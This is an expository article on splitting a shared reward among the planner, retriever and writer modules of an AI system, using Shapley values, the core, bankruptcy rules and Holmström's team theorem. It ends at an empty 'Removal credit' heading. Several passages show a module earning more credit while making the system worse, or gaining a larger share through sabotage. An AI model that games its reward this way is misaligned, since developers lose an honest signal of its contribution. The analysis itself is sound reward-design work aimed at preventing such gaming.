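# Splitting a shared reward among cooperating AI modules

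## What it means to split a reward among modules

Credit assignment in a modular AI system is the task of turning one score for the whole system into a separate reward for each part. It arises when developers can judge a final result but not the steps behind it. Consider a question-answering system with three modules, or parts that a developer can adjust separately. A planner (P) breaks the question into smaller ones, a retriever (R) searches a document collection for relevant passages, and a writer (W) composes the answer. A grader compares the answer with a reference and returns a single number between 0 and 1, the system reward. Nobody grades the plan or the passages. When the answer is wrong, the planner may have missed half the question, the retriever may have fetched the wrong page, or the writer may have misread the right one, and the developer can't tell which from the low reward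 alone. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a paper on training planner and worker agents together, attributes the difficulty to the fact that each role's output depends on the others, which makes its own contribution unclear.

Backpropagation is a good solution to the problem inside a single neural network. It carries the error at the output back through every layer to work out which way to adjust each weight. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes it as a theoretically sound way of turning global feedback into local feedback. But backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of differentiable operations, and a search call or a page of generated text breaks that chain. Developers of modular systems therefore usually use reinforcement learning instead.

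Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward, and making the better-rewarded actions more likely. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; in a language model the actions are words or pieces of words, and the model's weights determine the policy. A policy-gradient method changes those weights in small steps that raise the expected reward, by strengthening each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. The simplest version, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

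$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G\Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights, π for the policy, $a_t$ for the action in situation $s_t$, and G for the reward of the whole run. Credit assignment among modules touches only the last factor. In the update for the planner, a module reward $r_P$ takes the place of G.

The formula works even if G is not split among the modules. *The Credit Assignment Problem* illustrates this with a chief executive who receives a fraction of every quarter's profit, deserved or not. The undeserved payments are noise that eventually cancels out, but this can take many quarters. Similarly, a planner that wrote a poor plan receives a high reward whenever the writer still produces a good answer, and its training has to average out such accidents.

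The classic statement of the problem is in Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A chess program is told only whether it won or lost, though a vast number of internal decisions led to the result, and Minsky asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" His cautionary example was Friedberg's program-writing machine, an experiment of the late 1950s. The machine generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran each on a small task such as computing the AND of two bits, and after a success reinforced each instruction in its position in the program. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. The experimenters partly blamed search steps that were too small. Minsky thought the problem was giving credit to individual instructions, since an instruction does little by itself and only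 functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, can meaningfully be credited with a success.

### Credit among modules and credit over time

A single module may act many times before the score arrives. Spreading its reward over those actions, token by token or turn by turn, is called credit assignment over time, and most current research on credit assignment in language models addresses this problem. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed the literature from January 2024 to July 2026 and counted 56 methods that change how an outcome reward reaches individual actions, four of which are multi-agent. The emphasis is understandable because an agent that browses the web or repairs code may take a hundred turns, and if every turn receives the same credit, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

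Credit assignment among modules works one level higher, determining how much of the system reward goes to the planner as a whole before dividing that share among the lines of the plan. In a pipeline where each module acts exactly once, assigning credit to turns is the same as assigning it to modules, because each turn belongs to a different module. The two problems differ once the system calls the planner again after a failed search, because the planner's reward then has to cover two plans produced by the same weights. Modules also change one another's inputs, because a different plan leads to different searches, which give the writer different passages. Zhang treats this coupling as a separate obstacle and found that 7 of 42 papers read in full had a mechanism that explicitly responds to it.

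### Coalition scores

Measuring a module's contribution requires knowing how the system would have done without it. A coalition score, usually written v(S), is the system reward when only the modules in a subset S work and a default replaces each of the others. In the question-answering system, the default planner passes the question on unchanged, the default retriever returns no passages, and the default writer returns an empty answer. Suppose the average scores over many questions are as follows.

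| Working modules | Coalition score |
|---|---|
| None, P, R, or P and R | 0 |
| W | 0.30 |
| P and W | 0.40 |
| R and W | 0.60 |
| P, R and W | 0.90 |

The writer alone earns a reward of 0.30 from what it remembers. Adding the planner raises the reward by 0.10, and adding the retriever instead raises it by 0.30. Adding both raises it by 0.60, which is 0.20 more than the sum of the separate gains, presumably because good sub-questions are more useful when the retriever can look them up. The extra 0.20 makes the reward hard to divide, because neither the planner nor the retriever produces it without the other, and neither produces anything without the writer.

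These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured real tables of the same kind. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, which gives 16 subsets. By default, a small open model, Llama3-8b-instruct, fills all four roles. A module "works" when the model under test replaces Llama in its role. The default agent can complete some tasks, so a module's contribution in their tables is its improvement over a weak model, whereas with the blank-page writer above it is an improvement over no output. A different default can give the same module a different contribution, so the choice of default is part of the score's definition.

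In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an agent's prompt (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one document. Answers were scored by their word overlap with the reference answer. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, every combination that included tool use scored at least 0.14, and the rest scored at most 0.10. Tool use thus has roughly the same position as the writer in the invented table. Liu points out that this is partly because the tool-use component included the command for submitting an answer, and a module that controls that step can look indispensable for that reason.

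Unlike the scores in the invented table, Liu's sometimes fall when modules are added, and they are noisy. Tool use alone scored 0.284, while all five components together scored 0.210. The subset with everything except memory scored 0.254 in the full sweep, third best of the 32, but averaged only 0.170 when Liu repeated it over ten random seeds, slightly below the average for the complete set. Any rule that computes credit from coalition scores inherits this noise, and each additional module doubles the number of scores to measure. The two best-known solutions in cooperative game theory, the Shapley value and the core, both take such a table as input. The Shapley value is a module's average added score over all orders of joining, and the core is the set of divisions that give every subset at least its coalition score.

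### Three demands on module rewards

Module rewards add up when their sum equals the system reward, $r_P + r_R + r_W = G$. Economists call this property budget balance, and game theorists call it efficiency. It is meant to stop modules from increasing their total reward when the system reward has not increased. For example, if a developer gives the planner a reward of 0.05 for every sub-question to which the retriever finds a match, the planner can increase its reward by adding trivial sub-questions, even though the answers stay the same.

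In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) evolved a population of small programs that paid one another for the right to act on a puzzle, under a rule that whatever one program pays, another receives. When they broke the rule, the population learned to exploit each new source of money and left the hard problems unsolved. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed to essentially random programs. It is less certain how far these results apply to other kinds of training. In their economy, credit accumulates as wealth, and wealth decides which programs survive, so a false surplus keeps bad programs alive. A policy-gradient learner doesn't accumulate wealth, and doubling every module's reward only makes its update steps larger. The case for making the modules' shares add up to the total reward is strongest where credit accumulates,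 or where a developer uses it to compare modules or to pay their suppliers.

Alignment concerns what a module can gain by changing. A module reward is aligned when the module, with the others held fixed, can raise it only by raising the system reward. In symbols, if module i switches from behaviour $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the rest keep to $a_{-i}$, then

$$r_i(a_i', a_{-i}) > r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; G(a_i', a_{-i}) > G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

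This lets a developer freeze the planner and the retriever, train the writer on $r_W$ alone, and trust that a higher $r_W$ means better answers. Baum (1999) had the same aim in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, which presented a market among programs as a way to give each of them a motive to improve the performance of the whole system. Baum and Durdanovic warn that without conserved money and enforced property rights, agents can "earn money while harming the system".

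The definition covers only one module changing at a time, so it does not determine what happens when all three learn at once. A constant reward also satisfies the definition, because a module that can never raise its reward can never raise it harmfully, but a module cannot learn anything from a constant reward.

Coalition scores can subtly undermine alignment. Suppose training makes the writer answer more from memory and rely less on its partners' plan and passages. The scores might then change to the following.

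| Working modules | Coalition score with the self-reliant writer |
|---|---|
| None, P, R, or P and R | 0 |
| W | 0.60 |
| P and W | 0.60 |
| R and W | 0.60 |
| P, R and W | 0.80 |

The full system's score has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80. But the writer's score alone has doubled, and its score with only the planner's help has risen from 0.40 to 0.60. A rule based only on the full system's score counts this change as a loss, but one that also gives weight to partial teams may reward the writer more, even though the writer made the system worse.

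The remaining demand is a cap, an upper limit on the credit that one module may receive. It is meant to keep a module from receiving credit for the others' work, which the other two demands permit. Suppose the planner always receives the whole system reward and its partners receive nothing. These rewards add up to the system reward, and they are aligned because the planner gains only when the system gains and the others never gain. But the planner receives 0.90 here, although in the original table it never adds more than 0.30 to any set of partners. A natural cap is removal credit, the amount by which the system reward falls when a default replaces the module.

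Early learning systems show what happens without such a limit. John Holland's classifier systems chained many small rules together, and a scheme called the bucket brigade let each successful rule pass part of its reward back to the rules that had activated it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes the resulting parasites, which were rules that gained reward by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. Baum and Durdanovic describe a similar problem. Many of Holland's rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so any rule could gain by being active when the reward came, even if its action did damage. A cap would have helped only if someone could accurately estimate what each rule had contributed.

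### Equal shares

The simplest rule splits the shared reward G equally, giving each of n modules G/n. When the complete question-answering system scores 0.90, the planner, the retriever and the writer each receive 0.30. The planner receives 0.30 whether its plan made the answer possible or the other two modules succeeded in spite of it. If it is replaced by the default planner, which only passes the question along, the average score falls to 0.60 and each module, including the default planner, receives 0.20.

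Minsky also considered this rule, asking whether each decision in a task that involves a million of them could take a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works in special cases, where the parts being reinforced are sufficiently independent of one another, but that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. *CANTANTE* (2026) applies the same point in current practice. It has a language model compare several runs of the same query and give each agent a credit between −1 and +1, and it explicitly instructs the model not to infer identical contributions from identical system scores.

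Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) defend uniform credit in *AEL*. Their agent has a planner, tools and memory, and receives one score per episode. They convert that score into a number between 0 and 1 and use the same number for every part that is learning. They also tried finer rules, including one based on Shapley values, and report that these made performance worse. They explain that the scores are very noisy, since one of their two test tasks is managing a stock portfolio, and that errors compound when noisy scores are divided in more detail.

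## Theorems about dividing a fixed reward and capping each share

Equal shares ignore the coalition scores. Cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide what its members produce together, offers rules that use these scores and theorems about what such rules can guarantee. The theorems hold for any table of coalition scores, so they apply to a planner, a retriever and a writer as well as to business partners. Below, N is the set of all n modules, the system reward G equals v(N), and a system made up entirely of defaults scores 0 unless stated otherwise. The worked examples use invented scores, not figures from the works cited.

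### The Shapley value

Suppose a developer starts with a default in every position and switches in the real modules one at a time, in random order, crediting each with the change in score when it joins. A module's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The question-answering system has six such orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 and, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

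| Order of joining | Planner | Retriever | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, R, W | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| P, W, R | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| R, P, W | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| R, W, P | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| W, P, R | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| W, R, P | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.217 | 0.567 |

Each row adds up to 0.90, because its steps lead from a score of 0 to the full system's score. The averages therefore add up too, apart from rounding. The general formula is

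$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_s\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad w_s = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

where the sum runs over all subsets S without module i, s is the number of modules in S, and $w_s$ is the share of orders in which exactly those modules join before module i. With three modules, joining first and joining last have a weight of 1/3 each, and joining after one particular partner has a weight of 1/6. The writer's value is thus 0.30/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.60/6 + 0.90/3 = 0.567.

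Of the weights that give an average, only these satisfy four conditions at once. Efficiency means that the shares add up to v(N). Symmetry means that two modules that add the same amount to every subset receive the same share. The null-player condition means that a module that never changes the score receives nothing. Additivity means that if the score is the sum of two scores, say one for correctness and one for citations, each module's credit is the sum of its credits for the two. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, since its version of efficiency already covers null players. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the conditions determine the value of a given game even if they apply only to combinations of that game and its subgames, in which some of the players are missing. So a developer doesn't have to accept them for every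 possible system.

Game theorists have found additivity the hardest condition to defend, because people who play two games at once may behave differently than they would in each game alone. This objection is weaker here because the developer measures the coalition scores instead of predicting how players will bargain. Additivity also lets the developer compute credit question by question, since the Shapley value of an average score over 1,000 questions is the average of the Shapley values for each question.

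Calculating the shares another way shows why the conditions allow only one division. The developer can split the table into the gains that each group of modules adds beyond what its smaller groups produce. The writer produces 0.30 alone. The planner and the writer together add 0.10, the retriever and the writer add 0.30, and all three together add the last 0.20. Symmetry and the null-player condition require each gain to be split equally among the modules needed to produce it, and additivity lets the developer sum each module's shares. The planner receives half of 0.10 plus a third of 0.20, which is 0.117, as before.

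### The core and the cap it implies

The Shapley value is a single division. The core is a set of divisions, possibly an empty one. A division x belongs to it if the shares add up and every subset of modules receives at least its own coalition score:

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq N.$$

Among business partners, a group that receives less than v(S) would do better to leave and work alone. A planner and a writer can't leave, so for modules the core is only a standard of fairness to groups. But that standard implies a cap. Take the subset that contains everyone except module i. Its members must receive at least v(N∖{i}) between them, and since all the shares add up to v(N), what remains for module i is at most

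$$x_i \le v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The right-hand side is module i's removal credit, and no core division gives the module more than that.

In the running example, the removal credits are 0.30 for the planner, 0.50 for the retriever and 0.90 for the writer. The core contains every division in which the planner receives between 0 and 0.30, the retriever receives between 0 and 0.50, the two together receive at most 0.60, and the writer receives the rest. The writer can therefore receive between 0.30 and 0.90. The core includes both the Shapley division and the division that gives the writer everything, so it may do little to narrow the choice.

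The excess of a subset S is v(S) minus the total that S receives, so a large excess means that S receives much less than it scores on its own. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used it to train simulated teams in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, and note that it is unique and lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. For the running example, it gives the planner 0.150, the retriever 0.225 and the writer 0.525. The planner's share is halfway between the 0 that it scores alone and the 0.30 that the others lose without it.

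### Milnor's cap and the bankruptcy rules

John Milnor, a mathematician then working on game theory at the RAND Corporation, proposed a looser limit in 1952. A player should receive no more than the largest amount that it adds to any subset:

$$b_i = \max_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

He reasoned that a coalition would be foolish to keep a member who takes more than he contributes. *Remarks on the reasonable set of outcomes* (1987) derives the same upper limit from axioms, for games in which two separate groups never lose by combining.

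The Shapley value always stays within Milnor's cap, because it averages a module's additions and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Core divisions stay within the cap too, since they give each module at most its removal credit, which is one of those additions. In the question-answering system, the cap equals removal credit because every module adds most when both of its partners are already at work. Wherever additions grow with the team in this way, the Shapley value also stays within the stricter cap, removal credit.

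Milnor also considered a weak guarantee under which every group receives at least the lowest total it could score after splitting in two. Shapley's *On Milnor's Class L* (1971) constructs a 21-player game in which no outcome meets this guarantee.

The law of bankruptcy suggests a cap of a different kind. An insolvent debtor's creditors claim more than the estate holds, and a court must divide the estate without paying anyone more than they claimed. Yarahmadi, Shiri and colleagues (2021), in *A bankruptcy based approach to solving multi-agent credit assignment problem*, treat the system reward as the estate and the agents as creditors. If $d_i$ is agent i's claim, its share must satisfy

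$$0 \le x_i \le d_i, \qquad \sum_i x_i = G, \qquad \sum_i d_i \ge G.$$

Several rules satisfy these conditions. The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, but never more than they claimed. Constrained equal losses subtracts the same amount from every claim, but no share falls below zero. The Talmud rule applies constrained equal awards to half of each claim if the estate is smaller than half the total of claims. Otherwise, it gives everyone half of their claim and divides the rest by applying constrained equal losses to the remaining halves.

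How much protection such a cap gives depends on where the claims come from. In the 2021 paper, an agent's claim is its task start threshold, the lowest reward for which it will begin to work. In the later version, presented in *Bankruptcy-evolutionary games based solution for the multi-agent credit assignment problem* (Yarahmadi, Shiri and colleagues, 2023), an agent that receives less than its threshold works at correspondingly reduced strength. Neither threshold measures what the agent contributed, so an agent that contributes nothing can still have a large claim, and the cap only prevents it from receiving more than that claim. The later algorithm also relaxes the requirement that the awards add up to the full reward. It assigns awards one agent at a time and gives zero to any agent whose award would take the total over the reward, so part of the reward may remain undistributed.

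A developer could instead use removal credits as claims. In the running example they total 1.70, more than the 0.90 available, so the bankruptcy conditions hold and all four rules apply. In a common type of system, however, removal credits total too little to meet the condition that claims at least equal the estate.

### Modules that duplicate one another

Suppose a system has two interchangeable retrievers, and everything else about it is fixed. It scores 0.8 with one or both retrievers and 0 with neither. Removing just one doesn't change the score, so each has a removal credit of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The core therefore caps each retriever's share at 0, but the shares must sum to 0.8. No division can satisfy both requirements, so the core is empty.

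The conflict can arise even without perfect duplication. Shares that obey the cap can sum to G only if the removal credits total at least G. If they total less, a developer must either break the cap or leave part of the reward undistributed.

| | Each retriever | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Removal credit | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Milnor's cap | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The Shapley value gives each retriever 0.4, which satisfies Milnor's cap, since each adds 0.8 when added first and nothing when added second. Reading either the removal credit or the Shapley value as a measure of importance could mislead a developer. A developer who saw removal credits of 0 might discard both retrievers, and the system would then score 0. One who saw Shapley values of 0.4 might conclude that either retriever is worth half the system, although discarding just one would not lower the score.

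Counting the writer as a module too makes the core non-empty. Suppose the system scores 0.8 when the writer works with at least one retriever, and 0 otherwise. The writer's removal credit is now 0.8, so the core contains exactly one division, which gives the writer 0.8 and each retriever 0. Training the retrievers on that division would give them no signal. The Shapley value instead gives the writer 0.533 and each retriever 0.133.

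Designers deliberately build redundancy into systems, commonly by having several copies of a model answer the same question and accepting the majority's answer. Suppose three voters are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and ties are decided at random. One voter scores 0.80. Two voters also score 0.80, because a coin toss settles their disagreements. Three score 0.896. Removing any one of the three therefore lowers the score by 0.096, which is that voter's removal credit. The three credits sum to 0.288, less than a third of the 0.896 reward. Capping each share at removal credit would leave about two thirds of the reward undistributed, even though the vote is working as intended.

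Checking is a milder case because the cap causes no trouble when there is only one checker. A checker that corrects some of the writer's errors has a removal credit equal to the improvement it brings, and the writer's removal credit covers the rest. If the designer adds another checker that catches the same errors, both checkers' removal credits fall to 0, so this kind of cap penalises backups for being redundant. Milnor's cap avoids the problem, but only by allowing each duplicate as much credit as if the other did not exist.

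### Modules that do harm

Requiring the shares to sum to the reward caps each share at the whole reward only if no share can be negative.

Suppose module A scores 1 alone, module B scores 0 alone, and the two together score 0.5. B might be a "corrector" that often replaces A's right answers with wrong ones. A adds 1 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. B adds 0 if it joins first and −0.5 if it joins second, so its value is −0.25. The two values sum to 0.5, but A's credit is 1.5 times the system's reward and exceeds A's removal credit of 0.5. It is still within Milnor's cap, because A adds 1 when it joins first. The core is empty again, since A would have to receive at least 1 and the total reward is only 0.5.

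This cannot happen if adding a module never lowers the score, in symbols if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is part of T. The proof takes two steps. Under this condition every difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is zero or positive, and a Shapley value is an average of such differences, so no module's value is negative. Since the values sum to v(N),

$$\phi_i = v(N) - \sum_{j \ne i} \phi_j \le v(N).$$

The condition is strong for real systems. In Liu's test of prompt components, tool use alone scored higher than all five components together. Some of that gap may be noise, but a longer prompt can distract a model, and a mistaken critic can spoil a good draft. The condition also guarantees only the weak cap v(N). The two interchangeable retrievers satisfy the condition, yet each receives 0.4 although its removal credit is 0.

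A developer can force the condition to hold by scoring each subset at the best result that any part of it achieves. A and B together would then score 1, because A can achieve 1 when B does nothing, and the Shapley values would become 1 for A and 0 for B. But these credits add up to 1, while the system earned 0.5. They match the actual reward only after the developer removes B.

### Higher credit for a worse system

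A module can gain Shapley credit by making the system worse. The self-reliant writer scores 0.60 alone or with one partner but lowers the full system's score from 0.90 to 0.80. Its Shapley value nevertheless rises from 0.567 to 0.60/3 + 0.60/6 + 0.60/6 + 0.80/3 = 0.667.

The formula shows how this comes about. The writer's change doesn't affect any coalition without the writer, so its credit moves by the weighted changes in the four scores that include it:

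$$\Delta\phi_W = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.10) = 0.10.$$

Only the last term concerns the complete system that users will see. Its weight is 1/n, so in a system of ten modules the other 90% of the weight would fall on partial teams that run only in the credit calculation. If the writer's change had moved all four scores in the same direction, the writer's credit would have moved that way too. The Shapley value fails the alignment test only when a module's change worsens the full team's performance but improves that of smaller teams. The example proves that such a change can raise the module's credit, but it doesn't show how often training will produce such changes.

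The other rules that use coalition scores do no better here. The next table shows how each rule divides the original 0.90 and what share the writer gets after the change. The four bankruptcy rules use removal credits as claims.

| Rule | Planner | Retriever | Writer | Writer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.117 | 0.217 | 0.567 | 0.667 |
| Nucleolus | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.525 | 0.667 |
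| Proportional | 0.159 | 0.265 | 0.476 | 0.533 |
| Equal awards | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Equal losses | 0.033 | 0.233 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Talmud rule | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Equal shares | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.267 |

All six rules that respond to coalition scores give the writer a larger share for a worse system. The writer now relies less on its partners, so they add less. The planner's removal credit drops from 0.30 to 0.20 and the retriever's from 0.50 to 0.20. Under each of the six rules, the two partners' combined share falls by more than the 0.10 that the system lost. Because the shares must still add up to the total, the writer gets the difference.

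Equal shares pass the test because a fixed fraction of the reward can rise only when the reward does, but they ignore how much each module contributes. The writer module's removal credit also falls, from 0.90 to 0.80, when the system's reward falls. This is why removal credit attracts interest as a training signal, but the modules' removal credits don't sum to the total reward.

### A Shapley scheme for teams of language models

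In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training language-model teams on Shapley credit and claim several of the guarantees discussed above. Their framework, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is illustrated with a data-analysis team made up of a planner, a database agent that writes queries and an analyst that interprets the results. An evaluator scores the final output between 0 and 1, where 0 means failure. Yang and colleagues call this a finite credit pool and expect it to discourage runaway incentives.

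After a successful run, the developer would compute each agent's Shapley value by counterfactual replay. For example, to find the score without the database agent, the developer replays the recorded run up to that agent's first turn. After that, a default supplies that agent's output, and the other two agents write new messages with fixed random seeds. Each agent's reward for the run is its Shapley value, which may be negative.

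The next step divides that reward among the agent's messages. A judge, which may be another language model, labels each message +1 if it pushes in the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it pushes against it, and 0 if it does neither. If agent i sent $k_i$ messages, and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average of their labels, message t receives

$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}_i)\right), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

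Suppose the writer has a credit of 0.567 and sent three messages, labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 1/2, the messages receive 0.472, 0.189 and −0.094, which sum to 0.567. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so a mistaken label shifts credit among one agent's messages without affecting other agents. For an agent with negative credit, the signs reverse, and the messages that contributed most to the harm receive the largest penalties.

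Under the conservation guarantee, all message rewards in a run sum to the system reward. Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅), so this holds only if the defaults score 0 on their own. But Yang and colleagues also allow a frozen reference model as the default, and such a model may solve some tasks unaided. If the defaults alone score 0.20 and the full team scores 0.90, the credits total 0.70, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to no agent. Recording the 0.20 separately easily fixes this.

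The framework also guarantees that every Shapley value lies between −1 and 1 when every coalition score lies between 0 and 1, because adding a module can't change the score by more than 1. This keeps training updates from becoming enormous, but a module can still receive more than it contributed. In the example of the harmful module, A's credit of 0.75 is within the bounds but exceeds the whole system's reward of 0.5. Yang and colleagues suggest optional clipping of rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which would never change exact Shapley values because they are already in that range. Clipping A's credit to 0.5 would change it, but the two credits would then sum to 0.25 instead of the system reward of 0.5.

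Yang and colleagues also claim that duplication earns almost nothing, because an agent adds nothing when it repeats another's work. This is true only when the duplicate joins after the original. A duplicate of the 0.8 retriever adds 0.8 if it joins first, so its Shapley value is 0.4, taken entirely from the original. At the message level, they say that redundant steps receive almost no reward. But when all of an agent's messages are neutral, their formula divides the agent's credit equally among them, so ten empty messages earn as much in total as one.

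The most important claim for alignment is that an agent cannot increase its own share by sabotaging others. Yang and colleagues reason that sabotage lowers the coalition scores and therefore the pool to be divided. The self-reliant writer is a counterexample, because it shrank the pool from 0.90 to 0.80 and increased its credit from 0.567 to 0.667. Their argument does hold for an agent whose behaviour lowers some coalition scores and raises none, because every change in the formula is then zero or negative. But even such an agent can increase its fraction of the pool. Suppose the original writer spoils the full team's answers, so that the complete system scores 0.60 and all smaller teams score as before. The writer's credit falls to 0.467, but its fraction of the pool rises from 63% to 78%. A developer who trained agents on this fraction would reward the sabotage. Yang and colleagues define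 such a fraction, but they use the absolute credit as the reward.

Yang and colleagues handle failed runs separately. When the system reward is 0, the Shapley values must sum to 0, and they think using these values would blur responsibility and might punish agents that tried to repair the damage. But the values can be informative if some part of the team would have succeeded. If A alone scores 1, and both B alone and the full team of A and B score 0, then A receives 0.5 and B receives −0.5, so B correctly gets the blame. If every subset fails, all the values are 0 and therefore uninformative.

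The framework instead looks for the first error. A judge reads the run up to a given message and decides whether it is still on track, and a binary search finds the earliest point where it is not. Another judge examines the later messages, so it can still approve attempts to repair the error. Training pairs the harmful message with a better alternative for the same situation, which may come from a corrected version or a similar successful run, and the model learns to prefer the alternative. Conservation doesn't apply to this method because it doesn't divide a reward.

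Because repairs are allowed, the binary search can miss the first error. It is reliable only if a run that goes off track stays off track. Suppose an eight-message run goes wrong at message 2, recovers at message 4 and goes wrong for good at message 6. The search checks message 4 first, finds the run on track, and looks only at later messages. It returns message 6 instead of message 2, though message 6 may well be the more useful one to correct.

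Exact Shapley credit for a team of ten requires 1,024 coalition scores. Yang and colleagues recommend sampling M random orders, which takes about M × n replays for n modules, and using the method to calibrate models late in training. The sampled credits still sum to the total, because the modules' contributions in each order do, as long as every score is measured only once. Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and leave experiments for later, but SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains agents on Shapley-based credit.

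## Theorems about module rewards that follow the system's success

Any fixed positive shares of the system reward pass the alignment test, whether they are equal or, for example, 20% for the planner, 30% for the retriever and 50% for the writer. These rewards also add up to G on every run, so alignment and adding up to G don't conflict by themselves.

The size of a module's share hardly matters for training, because it only scales a policy-gradient learner's steps, and a higher learning rate can make up for a small share. But fixed shares violate any cap based on contribution, and they stop working properly once a module has something to gain or lose besides its share.

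### Private costs and Holmström's theorem

Developers sometimes penalise one module for its own behaviour, for example by subtracting a small amount from the writer's reward for every token it generates. If the writer gets 50% of the shared reward, it takes the whole penalty for a longer answer but receives only half of the improvement, so it writes too little. Economists call this free riding. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that a team can't fix it by dividing its output differently.

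In his model, each of n > 1 members chooses an effort $a_i$, which costs that member $c_i(a_i)$. The team's output is x(a). Nobody can observe the efforts, so member i's pay $s_i(x)$ can depend only on output, and the payments must sum to x whatever x turns out to be. Border (2004), whose lecture notes of the same title fill in the proof, assumes that output increases smoothly with every member's effort, without increasing returns, that costs are smooth and convex, and that members care only about pay minus cost. The best efforts $a^*$ are all positive and maximise output minus total cost, so for every member

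$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i^*).$$

But member i maximises $s_i(x(a)) - c_i(a_i)$ and stops where

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i).$$

Both equations hold at $a^*$ only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, so every member must receive the full value of a little extra output. But the payments sum to $x$, so their slopes sum to 1, and two or more members can't each have a slope of 1.

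The loss can be large. Suppose each of three modules can use a fraction $a_i$ of its token budget, which adds $0.3a_i$ to the system reward and costs $0.15a_i^2$. The best plan is for all three to use their full budgets. The system reward is then 0.90, the cost 0.45, and the net gain 0.45. If the modules split the reward equally, each receives only 0.1 per unit of $a_i$, so it uses only a third of its budget. The system reward drops to 0.30 and the net gain to 0.25.

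Border points out that this derivation covers only smooth payment rules, and a rule might have jumps. The full proof also covers those rules. Any member could work slightly less, so that output falls by a small amount ε. Near the best efforts, this saves that member about ε in cost, so its pay must fall by at least about ε to deter it. Since nobody can tell who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by that much, or about nε in total. But payments that always sum to output can fall by only ε in total.

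Paying the members less than they produced when output falls short solves this problem. Border's example gives each member a fixed amount if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. In the token example, a developer could give each module 0.25 if the system reward reaches 0.90. Each module spends 0.15, keeps 0.10, and would get no reward if it spent less. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) explains why a human team needs an outside party to enforce such a contract. After a shortfall, the members would rather cancel the contract and share what they have made, so they must promise that output to an outsider who will insist on collecting it. The outsider then profits when the team fails, which creates a new conflict of interest. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) calls this outsider a budget breaker and presents the role as a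 reason for firms to have outside owners. A developer who trains modules can play the role without this conflict, because undistributed module reward has no value to the developer.

Rasmusen also notes that such a contract may have other, worse equilibria. If the retriever uses none of its budget, the system reward can't exceed 0.60, so the planner and the writer have no reason to use theirs either.

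Holmström's theorem matters less for modules than for employees because a developer can count each module's tokens. If the writer receives half of the system reward, the developer can charge it half of its token cost, and the writer's reward will then balance system reward against token cost correctly. Alternatively, the developer can subtract all the token costs from G and share out the remainder. The theorem applies in full when costs are hidden, for example when outside companies supply the modules and pay their own computing bills. It also describes what happens when a developer adds a penalty to one module's share without scaling the penalty down to match.

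Economists have found exceptions. The Academy's review cites later work in which a team gets close to the best efforts with a balanced budget by aiming for slightly different efforts that make a cheat easier to identify. Rasmusen proves that sufficiently risk-averse members can reach the best efforts with a balanced budget if their contract threatens random punishments. His result doesn't apply to an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which is indifferent to risk because it maximises its average reward.

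### Removal credit

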